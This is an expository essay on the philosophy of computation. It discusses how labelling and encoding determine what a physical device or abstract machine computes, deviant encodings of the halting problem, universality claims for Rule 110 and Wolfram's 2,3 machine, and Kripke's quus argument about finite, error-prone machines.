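The proposal also separates devices that people treat as alike. An ordinary two-level AND gate and a three-range gate doing the same job have different patterns, so they perform different computations. If the three-range gate turned out to respond differently to voltages below 1 and between 1.5 and 3, it would perform yet another computation. Coelho Mollo accepts this, because a gate with more levels can do more. Dewhurst concedes that, taken to its extreme, his view might imply that no two physical systems perform the same computation. Shagrir objects that this conflicts with scientific practice. Vision scientists explain how a system detects edges by the function it computes from an image, and the explanation holds whatever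 further distinctions the system's components make.

Another suggestion, which Shagrir traces to Marcin Miłkowski, is that the device computes the whole set of functions it implements. For the adder, with labels chosen wire by wire, this set has 4,194,304 members. Once we have said what kind of labelling to allow, which functions belong to the set is not a matter of choice. But a person who wants the sum of 3 and 5 still has to pick one of them before entering the numbers. We also have to pick one when comparing devices. Two sensors may implement different sets and yet do their job by a function that belongs to both, and we have to single out that function to call the sensors equivalent.

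### Memory and feedback

A circuit allows fewer labellings if its outputs return to its inputs, because a returning signal must have the same label at both ends. Without that feedback, we can call a component that copies its input voltage to its output a NOT gate if we label high as 1 at the input but 0 at the output, and low the reverse. Under the same labels, an inverter, which turns high into low and low into high, copies its input. If a wire connects each component's output back to its input, the copier's voltage stays the same, while the inverter's alternates. The inverter's label then alternates too, under any labelling that gives high and low different labels and doesn't change over time.

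If a device without feedback gives a different output for each input, we can name its outputs so that it fits any one-to-one function between sets of that size. Feedback rules out most of these functions, but not all. Suppose the adder's output returns to one of its inputs at every tick, while the other input stays at the usual pattern for 1. The circuit counts up under the usual labels and down under the reversed ones, and it returns to its starting point after 256 ticks in both cases.

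Feedback doesn't settle how to group the voltages either. If the three-range gate's output is fed back into one of its inputs, an output in the middle range stays there whatever arrives at the other input. The circuit can't erase a stored 1 if the middle range counts as 1, or a stored 0 if it counts as 0.

### "Our own convention"

Stoica concludes that "what we believe computers do is our own convention". Besides the knob and switch, he relies on his main theorem, which concerns programs that keep their input in memory and run beside a clock that never returns to an earlier reading. Two runs of such a program on different inputs never pass through the same state. We can therefore rename the states of one run, step by step, as the states of the other, and read the result of the first as the result of the second.

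Stoica demonstrates this with six coins that two friends want to share equally: three of 5 cents, two of 10 and one of 25. The program tests only the division that gives every coin to one friend, and finds a difference of 60 cents. A decoding step then converts this result into the result for any other division. For instance, if the second friend gets the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin, the decoded difference is 0, so that division is fair. Stoica infers that the program carried out the computations for all 64 divisions at once.

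The best reply is that the decoding does the whole calculation itself. It subtracts twice the value of the coins that change hands, and 60 − 2 × 30 is 0. This requires the value of each coin and the division in question, and anyone who has these can work out the difference without the program. Stoica anticipates the objection that his decoding undoes the computation and repeats it for another division, and answers that he applies it as a single operation. But that operation still contains the whole calculation, so the program isn't needed. He also concedes that reading off every result takes a time proportional to 2ⁿ for *n* coins. By his own proof, moreover, the renaming leaves the algorithm the same and only exchanges one of its runs for another. At most, the theorem leaves open which division the program tested, not whether it was testing divisions.

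Stoica also rejects the demand that parts of a computation correspond to parts of the device. He argues that no machine could be universal if this were necessary, because a universal machine has to imitate machines with more internal states than it has. This is a good objection to requiring the same parts on both sides, but not to a looser requirement, since Turing's universal machine keeps the imitated machine's description and progress on separate parts of its tape.

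His simple examples are more persuasive than his theorem, because reversing a label involves no computation that could replace the device's own. The examples show that we choose by convention which voltage counts as 1. But even if we may reverse any label, his knob and switch fit only eight of the sixteen possible functions with two binary inputs and one binary output.

### What the labellings have in common

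Reversing the labels on the adder's wires never changes which wires affect which others. Under all 16,777,216 labellings, the rightmost output changes whenever exactly one of the two rightmost inputs changes, and no output depends on a column to its left.

Some facts stay the same even if we ignore the wires and rename whole patterns however we like, as long as different patterns get different names. Each of the adder's 256 outputs results from exactly 256 of the 65,536 input pairs. Multiplication modulo 256 gives 0 for 1,280 pairs and 1 for only 128, so no renaming of the pairs and outputs can turn the adder into a multiplier.

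Grouping voltages discards information, so the AND and OR descriptions of the three-range gate have less in common than two descriptions that only rename the ranges. But both follow from the same table of voltages, which doesn't change with the grouping. For example, if both inputs are in the middle range, the output is too.

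## Do computability and universality depend on the encoding?

Renaming the adder's inputs and outputs can't turn it into a multiplier. When a function has infinitely many inputs, renaming can do much more. It can even seem to solve the halting problem, which is to tell which programs eventually stop. No Turing machine can do this for programs written in the ordinary way. Of the programs that need no input, infinitely many stop and infinitely many run forever. Suppose we number those that stop 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the others 1, 3, 5 and so on. A machine given a program's number can then tell whether the program stops by checking whether the last digit is even.

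Philosophers call this a deviant encoding. The machine here is abstract and has an endless tape, so the encoding does not involve labelling voltages.

Most changes of encoding don't affect which functions are computable. Rescorla's *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* (2007) discusses a machine that doubles a row of strokes. If *n* strokes stand for *n*, it computes 2*n*. If *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n*, it computes 2*n* + 1. If *n* is written as *n* + 1 strokes in the input but as *n* strokes in the output, it computes 2*n* + 2. The function this machine computes depends on the encoding, but Turing machines as a group compute the same functions under all three encodings.

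The deviant encoding changes what the whole group can compute. Rescorla shows that the same trick works for any infinite set of whole numbers that also leaves out infinitely many, however hard it is to tell which numbers belong to it. *Deviant Encodings and the Turing Definition of Computability* (Copeland and Proudfoot 2003) describes related techniques, some of which rely on the encoding of the output instead of the input.

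Some functions are uncomputable under every encoding, at least if each numeral has the same meaning as an input and as an output. Boker and Dershowitz, in *The Influence of Domain Interpretations on Computational Models*, mention a rearrangement of a set of objects in cycles whose lengths are exactly the ordinary code numbers of the programs that never stop. Renaming the objects doesn't change these lengths. If a machine could compute the rearrangement under some encoding, we could list all the programs that never stop by applying the rearrangement repeatedly to each object until that object came back, and recording the number of steps. We can list the programs that stop by running all programs in parallel. Every program would then appear on one of the two lists, so a machine could solve the halting problem by waiting to see which, and no machine can do that.

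### Must the encoding itself be computable?

To use the deviant encoding, someone has to translate an ordinary program into its new number, which requires already knowing whether the program stops. The encoding, rather than the machine, supplies the result, as Putnam's map from the rock to the traffic light does. The obvious reply is that an encoding is acceptable only if a mechanical procedure can carry it out. Bédard's matching of strings with numbers meets this condition, because we only have to put a 1 in front of the string and read the result in binary.

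This reply is hard to turn into a definition without circularity. Turing machines work on strings of symbols, so which functions on numbers they compute depends on which encodings of numbers we allow. If we allow only "the computable ones", we explain what it is to compute a number from a number by assuming we already know what it is to compute a number from a string. The logician Richard Montague pointed this out in 1960, and the philosopher Stewart Shapiro raised the problem again in 1982. Rescorla accepts that the functions people can compute are exactly those that Turing machines compute under ordinary encodings, but he denies that Turing thereby analysed what it means to compute a function on numbers.

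We could try to avoid the circle by counting a function as computable only if, under every encoding, some machine computes it. But Shapiro proved that any such function must, for all but finitely many inputs, either give the same value or return the input unchanged, so even adding 1 fails the test. We could instead pick one encoding, such as rows of strokes, and define computability by that. This gives the right functions, but Rescorla objects that people have also calculated in Roman numerals and in the Babylonians' base 60. A definition built on strokes doesn't explain what makes all these notations suitable and the deviant one unsuitable.

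Shapiro proposed accepting an encoding if a machine can go from the numeral for any number to the numeral for the next. If a machine can do this and we know the new numeral for 0, we can find the new numeral for 50 by applying the machine 50 times. We can translate a new numeral back by counting up from 0 until we reach it. Since we can translate mechanically in both directions, machines compute the same functions under both encodings. The deviant encoding fails this test. If a machine could go from each program's deviant number to that of the next program in the ordinary order, we could count our way to any program's deviant number and check whether it was even.

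Rescorla found that Shapiro's test fails if a number may have several numerals. Suppose a set contains 0 and infinitely many other numbers, and no machine can tell which numbers belong to it. In a simplified version of his example, the numeral (5, 3) stands for the fifth member of the set plus 3. We get a numeral for the next number by writing (5, 4). But no mechanical procedure tells us in general which number such a numeral stands for, so the notation is useless for calculating. Rescorla concludes that what makes a notation acceptable is that people can mechanically work out what its numerals mean. When each number has only one numeral, Shapiro's test picks out the same notations as Rescorla's criterion, but he still objects that the test doesn't explain why they are acceptable.

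Shapiro also suggested that, strictly speaking, people and machines compute only functions on strings, because they handle marks on paper, not numbers. Rescorla replies that using marks to stand for numbers is still a way of computing with numbers, and that it would be strange to deny that the multiplication method taught in schools computes products. But he agrees that functions on strings don't raise the same problem. A string of three strokes is by definition written with three strokes, whereas nothing about the number three favours one numeral over another.

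This matters for the halting problem because a program in ordinary notation is already a string. No Turing machine can correctly tell, for every such string, whether the program halts, and changing the encoding doesn't alter that. The machine that checks the last digit solves a different problem about strings, and we can choose only whether to call that problem the halting problem.

Copeland and Proudfoot argued in 2003 that anyone who defines computability by Turing machines needs some way of excluding deviant encodings, but in *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability* (2010) they defend Turing's analysis against the charge of circularity. Papazov and Flammarion, in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025), try to avoid the circularity by using first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. They call an encoding reasonable if a Turing machine can produce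 it from the objects' inherent descriptions in that language, on the grounds that we can't talk meaningfully about the objects without such descriptions. This helps only if we can say which descriptions are inherent. If we may describe a program as "the third one that stops", a Turing machine can turn that description into the deviant number 4.

### Two counters

Even a computable encoding can affect what a weak machine can compute. A two-counter machine has a finite program and two counters that can each hold a whole number of any size. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or choose its next instruction based on whether a counter is zero.

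Janis Barzdins, Rich Schroeppel and Frances Yao independently proved that no two-counter machine can compute 2ⁿ if it starts with *n* in one counter and 0 in the other. But two-counter machines can compute every computable function if they start with 2ⁿ instead of *n* and we read a final value of 2ᵐ as the answer *m*.

They do this by storing several numbers in one. Since a number has only one factorisation into primes, the number 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ determines *a*, *b* and *c*. If these are 3, 1 and 0, for example, the counter holds 24. To add 1 to *a*, the machine doubles 24. It repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first counter and adds 2 to the second, until the first is empty and the second holds 48. To subtract 1 from *b*, it divides by 3, removing 3 from one counter for every 1 it adds to the other, which leaves 16. To check whether *b* is zero, it tries the same division, which leaves a remainder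 only if *b* is zero.

With further primes, two counters can imitate any number of counters in this way. A machine with enough counters can imitate a Turing machine, because we can treat the symbols on each side of the head as the digits of a number. If the input is *n* and all the other imitated counters start at zero, one of the real counters has to start at 2ⁿ, which a two-counter machine can't compute from *n*. A third real counter would remove this limitation, since it could count down from *n* while the other two doubled a number *n* times.

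Unlike the deviant encoding, this one turns *n* into 2ⁿ in a predictable number of steps and gives no information about which programs stop. The machine still does nearly all of the computation, so it seems fair to say that it computes every computable function from suitably encoded input. But it is equally correct to say that the machine can't compute 2ⁿ if *n* must be entered as *n*.

### Which models gain from a new encoding?

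Boker and Dershowitz ask which other models of computation behave like this. They call a model interpretation-complete if no new encoding lets it compute everything it computed before and more. Any encoding is allowed as long as it gives different objects different codes. Two-counter machines aren't complete, and neither is Church's lambda calculus, a system for defining functions, if we take its domain to be all its formulas. Machines with one counter, or with three or more, are complete. So are Turing machines, as they had already announced in *Comparing Computational Power* (2005).

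No new encoding lets Turing machines compute all their old functions and more, because one of the old functions is adding 1. If a Turing machine can add 1 under the new encoding, it can translate between the two encodings by counting, as in the argument for Shapiro's test. Turing machines can then compute any function under the old encoding that they can compute under the new one, by translating the input, carrying out the computation and translating the result back. This argument doesn't apply to two-counter machines, because they can add 1 under the new encoding, by doubling, but can't translate between the encodings.

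The deviant encoding lets Turing machines compute the halting function, so it must therefore stop them from computing some functions they ordinarily can. Under that encoding, no machine can go from one program to the next in the ordinary order, or take the deviant codes of an arbitrary program and its input and compute the program's output. If a machine could do either, Turing machines could compute the halting function as well as everything they ordinarily compute, which completeness rules out.

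Boker and Dershowitz conclude that we should ask about the computability of sets of functions, not of single functions. They quote the logician John Myhill's observation that undecidability is a property of classes of problems. If we treat programs as bare objects, with no order and no internal structure, the halting function and the function that separates even numbers from odd are the same function with different names for the inputs. They differ in how the objects relate to other functions, such as the function that takes each object to the next. On this approach, the Church-Turing thesis is the claim that no effective model of computation is more powerful than Turing machines, whatever objects it works on.

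So we also can't compare two models just by checking which computes more functions. Boker and Dershowitz describe a model that can apply any computable function to the even numbers but leaves every odd number unchanged, so it computes only some of the computable functions. If we encode *n* as 2*n*, however, it computes all of them, and if we encode *n* as 2*n* + 1, it computes only the identity function. They therefore call model A stronger than model B only if A can match B under some encoding and B can't match A under any.

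Comparing models of computation that work on different kinds of object requires encodings. Dershowitz (2021) recounts in *Let's Be Honest* that Turing used them in 1936 to show that his machines and the lambda calculus have equal power. Turing encoded the description of a machine as a decimal number, and then that number as a formula of the lambda calculus.

### Real numbers

For whole numbers, every encoding that passes Shapiro's test, with one numeral for each number, gives the same computable functions. This is not true of real numbers. Most of them have infinitely many digits, so a machine can only print better and better approximations, and there is more than one sensible way to do that. It might print fractions, the *n*th of which is guaranteed to be within 1/2ⁿ of the number, or it might print fractions that rise towards the number, or fall towards it, with no guarantee of how close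 they are.

The choice affects which numbers count as computable. Let *h* be the number between 0 and 1 whose *k*th binary digit is 1 if program *k* stops and 0 if it runs forever. A machine can approach *h* from below by starting at 0, running all the programs in parallel and adding 1/2ᵏ whenever program *k* stops. But no machine can approach it from above. If one could, we could run both machines together until their results were close enough to settle the first digit, then the second, and so on. We could then work out whether each program stops, which no machine can do for every program. So *h* is computable if rising fractions are enough, but not if we require falling fractions or a guarantee. The number 1 − *h*, by contrast, is computable only if falling fractions are enough.

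Unlike the deviant encoding, these conventions don't require anyone to do something that no machine can do. The right one depends on the purpose. Rising fractions are enough to show that a number is greater than one half, if it is, but to find its digits we also need a guarantee of how close the fractions are to it.

Two conventions can also agree about which numbers are computable but disagree about which functions are. Suppose a machine reads the decimal digits of a number and must write the digits of three times that number. While it is reading 0.333…, it can't write the first digit of the answer, because a later 4 would make the product more than 1 and a later 2 would make it less. If the machine instead receives fractions guaranteed to be within a known error of the number, it can multiply them by 3, starting from more accurate ones because the multiplication triples the error.

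### What makes a machine universal?

Universality raises the same issue, because a universal machine has to receive other machines' programs and inputs in encoded form. If the encoding is allowed to do too much of the computation, a very simple machine will seem universal. In 1956 the logician Martin Davis proposed a definition that doesn't mention any particular encoding. He considered machines that start with finitely many symbols on an otherwise blank tape. Such a machine is universal if, for every Turing machine *T*, some computable function turns each input of *T* into a starting position from which the machine stops if and only if *T* stops on that input.

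The function that prepares the starting position may be slow and complicated, but it always finishes, so without the machine it can't determine whether *T* stops. If we extend the definition to counters, some two-counter machine is universal, because the function that turns *n* into 2ⁿ is computable. The machine can't produce 2ⁿ, but that doesn't matter here because the definition concerns only whether the machine stops, not what it outputs. The definition also doesn't require the machine's steps to match those of *T*, whereas Wolpert and Korbel's account of physical computation does.

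Papazov and Flammarion distinguish an abstract machine from a computational model, which also includes rules for entering inputs and reading outputs. Under their rules for Turing machines, which are typical, the input is written on an otherwise blank tape, the machine finishes by entering a special state, and it produces an output only if the tape then holds a single unbroken string. Two famous claims about very simple systems depend on relaxing such rules.

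Rule 110 acts on an endless row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this rule is universal.

Cook showed that Rule 110 can imitate any cyclic tag system, a device that rewrites a word made of 0s and 1s. At each step, the device removes the word's first digit, adds the current block from a fixed list to the end if that digit was 1, and moves on to the next block, returning to the start of the list after the last. With the blocks 11 and 0, for example, the word 10 becomes 011, then 11, then 111, then 110. Cyclic tag systems can imitate any Turing machine. In Cook's construction, the middle of the row holds the word. A pattern repeating forever to the right supplies the blocks repeatedly, and another repeating forever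 to the left supplies moving signals that the construction uses up as it runs.

The row therefore starts with infinitely many 1s, which the usual rules for Turing machines don't allow. But a blank tape also repeats a single symbol forever. If we imitate one universal tag system, the patterns on both sides stay the same for every input, and only a finite stretch in the middle changes. A repeating pattern contains only finite information, so nobody can hide the answers for infinitely many inputs in it. Cook's condition is therefore mild, although his proof doesn't show that Rule 110 is universal when all but finitely many cells start at 0. Specialists call systems that need a repeating background weakly universal. Rule 110 also never stops, so we have to choose some event, such as the appearance of a particular pattern, to count as the end of a computation.

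The other claim set off a dispute. In 2007 Wolfram offered $25,000 for a proof that a certain Turing machine with two states and three symbols was or was not universal. The machine has six rules, and none of them allows it to stop. Alex Smith, a student at the University of Birmingham, won the prize by proving that it could simulate cyclic tag systems. But his starting tape was filled with an infinite, non-repeating sequence of symbols. Smith argued that this was legitimate because the procedure for writing the tape was not universal, so the universality had to come from the machine.

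Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that by this standard a linear bounded automaton would be universal too. Such an automaton is a Turing machine that can't leave the stretch of tape its input occupies, so it can enter only finitely many configurations. If it could retry a computation on longer and longer stretches, all prepared in advance, it would eventually complete any computation that stops. Smith replied that someone would have to restart such a machine on each new stretch, whereas his machine moved on by itself.

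Smith's reply answers Pratt's example, but a simpler example shows that Smith's condition on the tape is too weak. Suppose we want to know whether some program stops. We prepare an endless tape on which square *k* holds a 1 if the program has stopped within *k* steps and a 0 if it hasn't. The procedure for filling in a square always finishes, so it isn't universal by Davis's definition. Now take a machine that only moves right until it finds a 1. It stops if and only if the program stops, and we can prepare a similar tape for any program. If such tapes were acceptable inputs, this machine would be universal. This doesn't work on a repeating tape, because the machine either finds a 1 within the first full repetition or never finds one.

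Smith's machine plainly does far more than look for a 1, and the example doesn't show that the machine's computation is already done in preparing its tape. But to call the machine universal, we need a stricter limit on how we may prepare an infinite tape, and an argument that Smith's tape respects that limit. His proof leaves open whether the machine is universal on a tape that is blank or repeats outside a finite stretch.

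## Does a machine with finite memory compute addition, or only part of it?

Smith's machine and Rule 110 are abstract, so they can have endless tapes. A pocket calculator has room for perhaps ten digits and will do only finitely many sums before it wears out. Yet people say that it adds, and addition has infinitely many inputs. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that nothing in the calculator itself makes it true that it adds.

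Kripke's argument grew out of a puzzle about people, which he published in 1982 in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates the puzzle with the sum 68 + 57. Suppose someone who has never dealt with numbers as large as 57 answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus or quaddition. It gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise, so if she meant quus, she should now answer 5. All her earlier answers fit both functions. If she cites a general rule she once learned, the sceptic asks what she meant by the words of the rule. The puzzle doesn't depend on the number 57, since everyone has some limit beyond which they have never calculated.

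Kripke agreed that the suggestion is "absolutely wild", but he asked what fact about the person makes it false. He presented this puzzle as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*), but the argument about machines was his own. He sketched it in a long footnote to the book and developed it in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs it from a transcript of one of those lectures. Kripke's target was functionalism, especially the version that treats mental states as states of a program that the brain runs. This version assumes that there is a fact about which program a piece of hardware runs, and Kripke used multiplication to argue that there isn't.

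### Two states are enough to add

Brains and calculators have limited storage, so Kripke first compared them with finite automata. Burgess reports that Kripke spent much of the lecture explaining why these automata can add but cannot multiply.

An automaton can add two binary numbers column by column from the right with only two states, one for each value of the carry. It outputs one digit of the answer per column, and the input continues with 0s after the last digits.

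| State | Incoming digits | Digit of the answer | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| no carry | 0 and 0 | 0 | no carry |
| no carry | 0 and 1 | 1 | no carry |
| no carry | 1 and 1 | 0 | carry |
| carry | 0 and 0 | 1 | no carry |
| carry | 0 and 1 | 0 | carry |
| carry | 1 and 1 | 1 | carry |

For 3 + 5, or 011 + 101, it outputs 0 three times, with a carry each time, and then 1. Written from right to left, these digits form 1000, or 8. These six lines are enough to add numbers of any length.

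No such table exists for multiplication, however many states we allow. Suppose an automaton with *k* states multiplies 2ⁿ by itself, where *n* is greater than *k*. In binary, 2ⁿ is a 1 followed by *n* 0s, and the product is a 1 followed by 2*n* 0s. The automaton receives *n* columns of 0s, then a column with two 1s, then only 0s. In the *n* columns after the two 1s, it must output 0 each time until the last, when it must output 1. Its input is the same in all these columns, so its output can depend only on its state. But it has fewer than *n* states, so it must enter two of these columns in the same state. It outputs only 0s from the first of the two until it reaches the second, so it will repeat those 0s forever and never output the 1.

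An automaton with three states, for example, can't multiply 16 by 16 in binary. After the column with the two 1s, it would have to output 0, 0, 0, 1, but it has no new state left for the last digit. Automata with more states fail in the same way on larger numbers.

The proof depends on the encoding. If we wrote each number as a list of the exponents of its prime factors and lined up the lists, an automaton could multiply numbers by adding the matching exponents. Addition would then be hard, because the prime factors of a sum have no simple relation to those of the numbers added.

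The two-state adder shows that a finite table can determine infinitely many answers. The table even excludes quus. Both 1 + 1 and 65 + 1 have two 1s in the rightmost column, but quus gives 2 (binary 10) for the first pair and 5 (binary 101) for the second, so the rightmost digit of the answer should be 0 in one case and 1 in the other. The automaton has to output that digit before it receives the other columns, so no automaton that works this way can compute quus. Raising the limit above 57 makes no difference, since we can replace 65 with a larger odd number.

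Unlike the two-state adder, an ordinary calculator has to hold both numbers and the answer in its own memory, so it runs out of room for sums as well as products. In *Can Calculators Add?*, the philosopher Philip Goff (2021) imagines a calculator that works only for numbers below 100. He concludes that there is no fact about whether it adds or computes a version of quus that gives 5 for larger numbers.

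Strictly speaking, the calculator computes neither function, because for larger numbers it outputs neither the sum nor 5. One of Goff's readers suggested a more neutral description, that the calculator computes a function which equals addition for small numbers and has no value for large ones. On this view, it computes only part of addition. We could check this claim completely, since testing the 8-bit adder on all 65,536 pairs of inputs would take less than a tenth of a second at a million sums per second. This description deals with large numbers by leaving them out, but machines also make errors with small numbers, and Kripke's main argument concerns errors.

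### Every machine breaks down

A functionalist might prefer to compare the brain with a Turing machine, which never runs out of tape. Kripke replied that what people call a Turing machine should be called a Turing program, because it is abstract. Any hardware that runs the program will occasionally malfunction and eventually break down for good. So no physical machine outputs the product of every pair of numbers, and other functions fit everything it will ever do as well as multiplication does.

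Burgess calls one of these functions nultiplication. It gives the product if both inputs are less than *N* and 0 otherwise, where *N* is a power of 10 safely greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. That *N* is too small, because it has only about a hundred digits and encryption software routinely multiplies numbers with more than 600. If *N* instead has more digits than there are particles to write them with, no machine will ever receive an input for which nultiplication and multiplication differ.

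Kripke objects to the natural answer that a machine multiplies if it *would* output the product whenever it did not malfunction. He argues that "*x* is malfunctioning" does not describe a physical property of *x*, and Burgess considers this the most important point of the lecture. A thing malfunctions if it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and about four hundred years ago physicists stopped explaining things by what they are supposed to do. A relation between a device and a program may be physical, namely that *x* is malfunctioning *if we consider it as an implementation of program y*. Burgess adds that, strictly, the relation has a third term, which is how we match the device to the program, since the same device can implement the same program under different labellings.

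Suppose someone cuts the wires that carry digits from one column of the 8-bit adder to the next, so that every incoming carry is 0. Given 3 and 5, the circuit now outputs 6, or 110 in binary, because 011 and 101 differ in the two left-hand columns. It is malfunctioning as an implementation of addition modulo 256, but working correctly as an implementation of XOR applied to each column separately, an operation common in encryption. As an implementation of XOR, it was malfunctioning earlier, when it output 8. We can test these claims with a voltmeter, but no measurement could show that the circuit is malfunctioning independently of any program.

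The philosopher Edward Feser makes the same point about stuck gears and melted components, which count as failures only relative to a program. One of his readers gives the example of a fuse, which is designed to burn out. A fuse and a length of ordinary wire both melt when the current becomes too strong, but melting is a failure only in the wire.

In *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, Jeff Buechner (2011) describes the result as a circle. We have to set aside a machine's breakdowns to find out which function it computes, but we have to know which function it computes to tell which events are breakdowns. Suppose a machine somehow received an input larger than *N* and output 0. That output is an error if the machine was running a program for multiplication, but correct if it was running one for nultiplication. We must therefore decide which program it was running before we can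 say what it would have output without malfunctioning.

Buechner adds that unless we idealise a machine's behaviour, it might be computing any function. This is true if we can dismiss as many of its outputs as we like as errors. Even a brick would then count as a multiplying machine that has always been broken. In practice, people accept a claim about what a machine computes only if it treats few outputs as errors, which rules out most functions. An intact adder, for example, would have to make too many errors to count as a multiplier. The remaining functions agree on nearly everything the machine does, as multiplication and nultiplication do.

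### A machine that fell from the sky

Kripke accepted that ordinary machines offer a way out of the circle. Engineers design a calculator to run a particular program, and their intention determines what counts as a malfunction. The cut wires are damage if the engineers built the adder to add, but a modification if they wanted XOR and cut the wires themselves. Kripke contrasted such machines with one that just "fell from the sky". Nobody intended it to do anything, so we can treat it as an implementation of various programs, and nothing favours one over the others.

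He thought that brains were in this position. Burgess points out that assuming a god designed them would help only if the god had also told us what they were for. Feser reports Buechner's argument that natural selection can't take the designer's place, because for any program we might say evolution has given us, there is another with equal survival value. This seems right if the two programs differ only for numbers that no animal could encounter. It's less plausible for quus with a limit of 57, because a brain would need an extra mechanism to treat larger numbers differently, and that mechanism would use resources.

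Burgess also doubts that the argument applies to every form of functionalism. Some functionalists define mental states by their typical causes and effects rather than comparing the mind with a program. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries tend to produce and that makes people seek help. Burgess cannot see how the difference between an ideal machine and a real one counts against this view.

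For artefacts, the designer's intention settles the matter only if there is a fact about what the designer intends. Burgess writes that you can't ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying, but you can ask him, and he will say "multiplying". The quus puzzle then arises for what he means by that word. Kripke's response, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, appeals to a community of speakers. Goff instead takes it as certain that he adds and does not quadd when he does arithmetic, and concludes that his thinking can't consist merely in the physical workings of his brain. Anyone who finds that conclusion incredible can deny that it is certain he adds, as some of his readers do.

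People may also intend a machine to do less than its name suggests. The engineers who designed the 8-bit adder may well have specified its output for all 65,536 pairs of inputs, including 44 for 200 and 100. If so, they intended it to compute a finite function, addition modulo 256, and it works as intended when it outputs 44. Someone who buys it to add up prices may have a different intention and complain that the total is wrong.

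### Looking inside

Many people who hear Kripke's argument reply that we should look inside the machine. Vincent Torley, a former computer programmer, made this reply in a comment on Feser's account. He agrees that inputs and outputs are ambiguous, but he thinks logic gates are not. If we found a calculator on an alien planet, he writes, we could work out whether it added or quadded.

He is right for a limit as low as 57. A quus calculator needs a part that compares each input with 57 and another that replaces the sum with 5. If an engineer finds no such parts in a calculator, it doesn't compute quus under any straightforward labelling. Inspecting the parts provides much more evidence than a list of past answers, because it shows how the machine would respond to inputs it has never received.

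But if the limit lies beyond the calculator's capacity, there is no part to look for. The 8-bit adder has no component that compares its inputs with *N*, and no ninth wire. Another of Feser's readers describes a Texas Instruments calculator that displays "Error" when a result exceeds about 10⁹⁹. We can examine the circuit to find out exactly when and how the message appears, but we still have to ask whether the calculator is then failing to add or correctly computing a function that has "Error" as one of its values.

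In *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), the logician and linguist Edward Stabler claimed that a very small change to the standard account of computing would avoid Kripke's circle. He proposed that a machine with a limited life can compute a function with infinitely many inputs, provided it would give the right outputs if normal operating conditions lasted long enough. To avoid the circle, we have to describe these conditions without mentioning the function. This seems possible for an electronic circuit, where we could require a supply of between 4.75 and 5.25 volts, a temperature of between 0 and 70 °C, and unbroken connections.

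This works well for the two-state adder, which needs no new parts to add longer numbers and only has to keep working while the digits arrive. It resembles the glass in Simon Blackburn's reply to Kripke. The glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. We can ascribe this disposition to the glass because its physical structure would be the same there as here.

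Paul Boghossian objected that people are different, since someone might need a brain the size of the universe to add sufficiently large numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person with such a brain might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she has the potential to become world champion. The objection also applies to a machine that multiplies. As the proof about 2ⁿ shows, such a machine needs more memory as the numbers grow, so more time under normal conditions won't be enough. We would have to imagine a larger machine, but one way of enlarging it produces a machine that multiplies numbers above *N*, and another produces one that outputs 0 for them.

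A single AND gate needs no memory and has only four combinations of inputs, so it raises the problem of error without the problem of infinity. Suppose its output at 20 °C is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise, but at 200 °C its output is always low. We can describe its behavior at both temperatures without mentioning a function. The gate therefore computes AND at one temperature and a constant function at the other, and both are physical facts. To say that it computes AND and malfunctions when hot, we must treat only the lower temperature as normal. Engineers do so because they built the gate to be used at about that temperature. If no one had designed it, we could only list what it does at each temperature. Stabler can therefore define computing relative to given conditions without circularity, but choosing the conditions requires something beyond that definition.

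### Building the infinite function from small steps

In 2020, Jared Warren proposed a more detailed answer about what people mean by "+", and his method also suits machines. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains it with a person who calculates so slowly that she would die before she finished adding 714,231,723,055,439 and 231,135,230,349,825. She therefore isn't disposed to give the answer, but she is disposed to carry out every step. Even in the fourteenth column, which she won't live to reach, she would only have to add 1, 3 and any carry. Warren says she has a composite disposition to give the correct sum, because she would give it if all these linked dispositions took effect.

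The two-state adder has the same structure. The six lines of its table describe everything it does in one column, and the carry links each column to the next. So Warren doesn't need to credit a finite machine with an infinite list of answers. This is a good reply to the problem of large numbers, at least if the machine doesn't have to store more and more information as it goes.

To deal with mistakes, Warren adds three conditions. The person must give the sum in the overwhelming majority of situations, her answers must be stable when she checks them repeatedly, and the circumstances must be normal, meaning that nothing interferes with the general working of her mind. If her dispositions that meet these conditions match addition, then "+" means addition.

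Several philosophers have asked whether these conditions already assume what they should explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who meets them could mean a function like quus and consistently make the same mistakes. To rule this out, the description of normal circumstances would have to exclude infinitely many such functions without mentioning what she means. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, notes that people answer differently with and without oxygen, yet nobody says that oxygen interferes with their thinking. Warren can reply that the human mind evolved where there was oxygen, but this reply doesn't work for a machine that fell from the sky, because it has no such history.

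Berg also constructs a function that passes the test of stability. In the example, a person repeats the same sum and always adds. The sceptic says that she means a function that follows quus on prime-numbered attempts and addition on all others. By this standard, her answers at attempts 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on are wrong. But primes become rarer, making up 25 of the first 100 numbers and about 8 per cent of the first million, and their share tends to zero. The share of her answers that are wrong therefore also tends to zero, as Warren requires. Warren could perhaps tighten the condition to exclude this example.

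Guardo's objection doesn't depend on such examples. He grants that in normal conditions a person's dispositions match addition. But she is also disposed to answer differently when drunk or exhausted, and she has those dispositions even while she is sober. Guardo asks why only her dispositions for normal conditions should determine what she means. It would be circular to answer that they give the correct sums.

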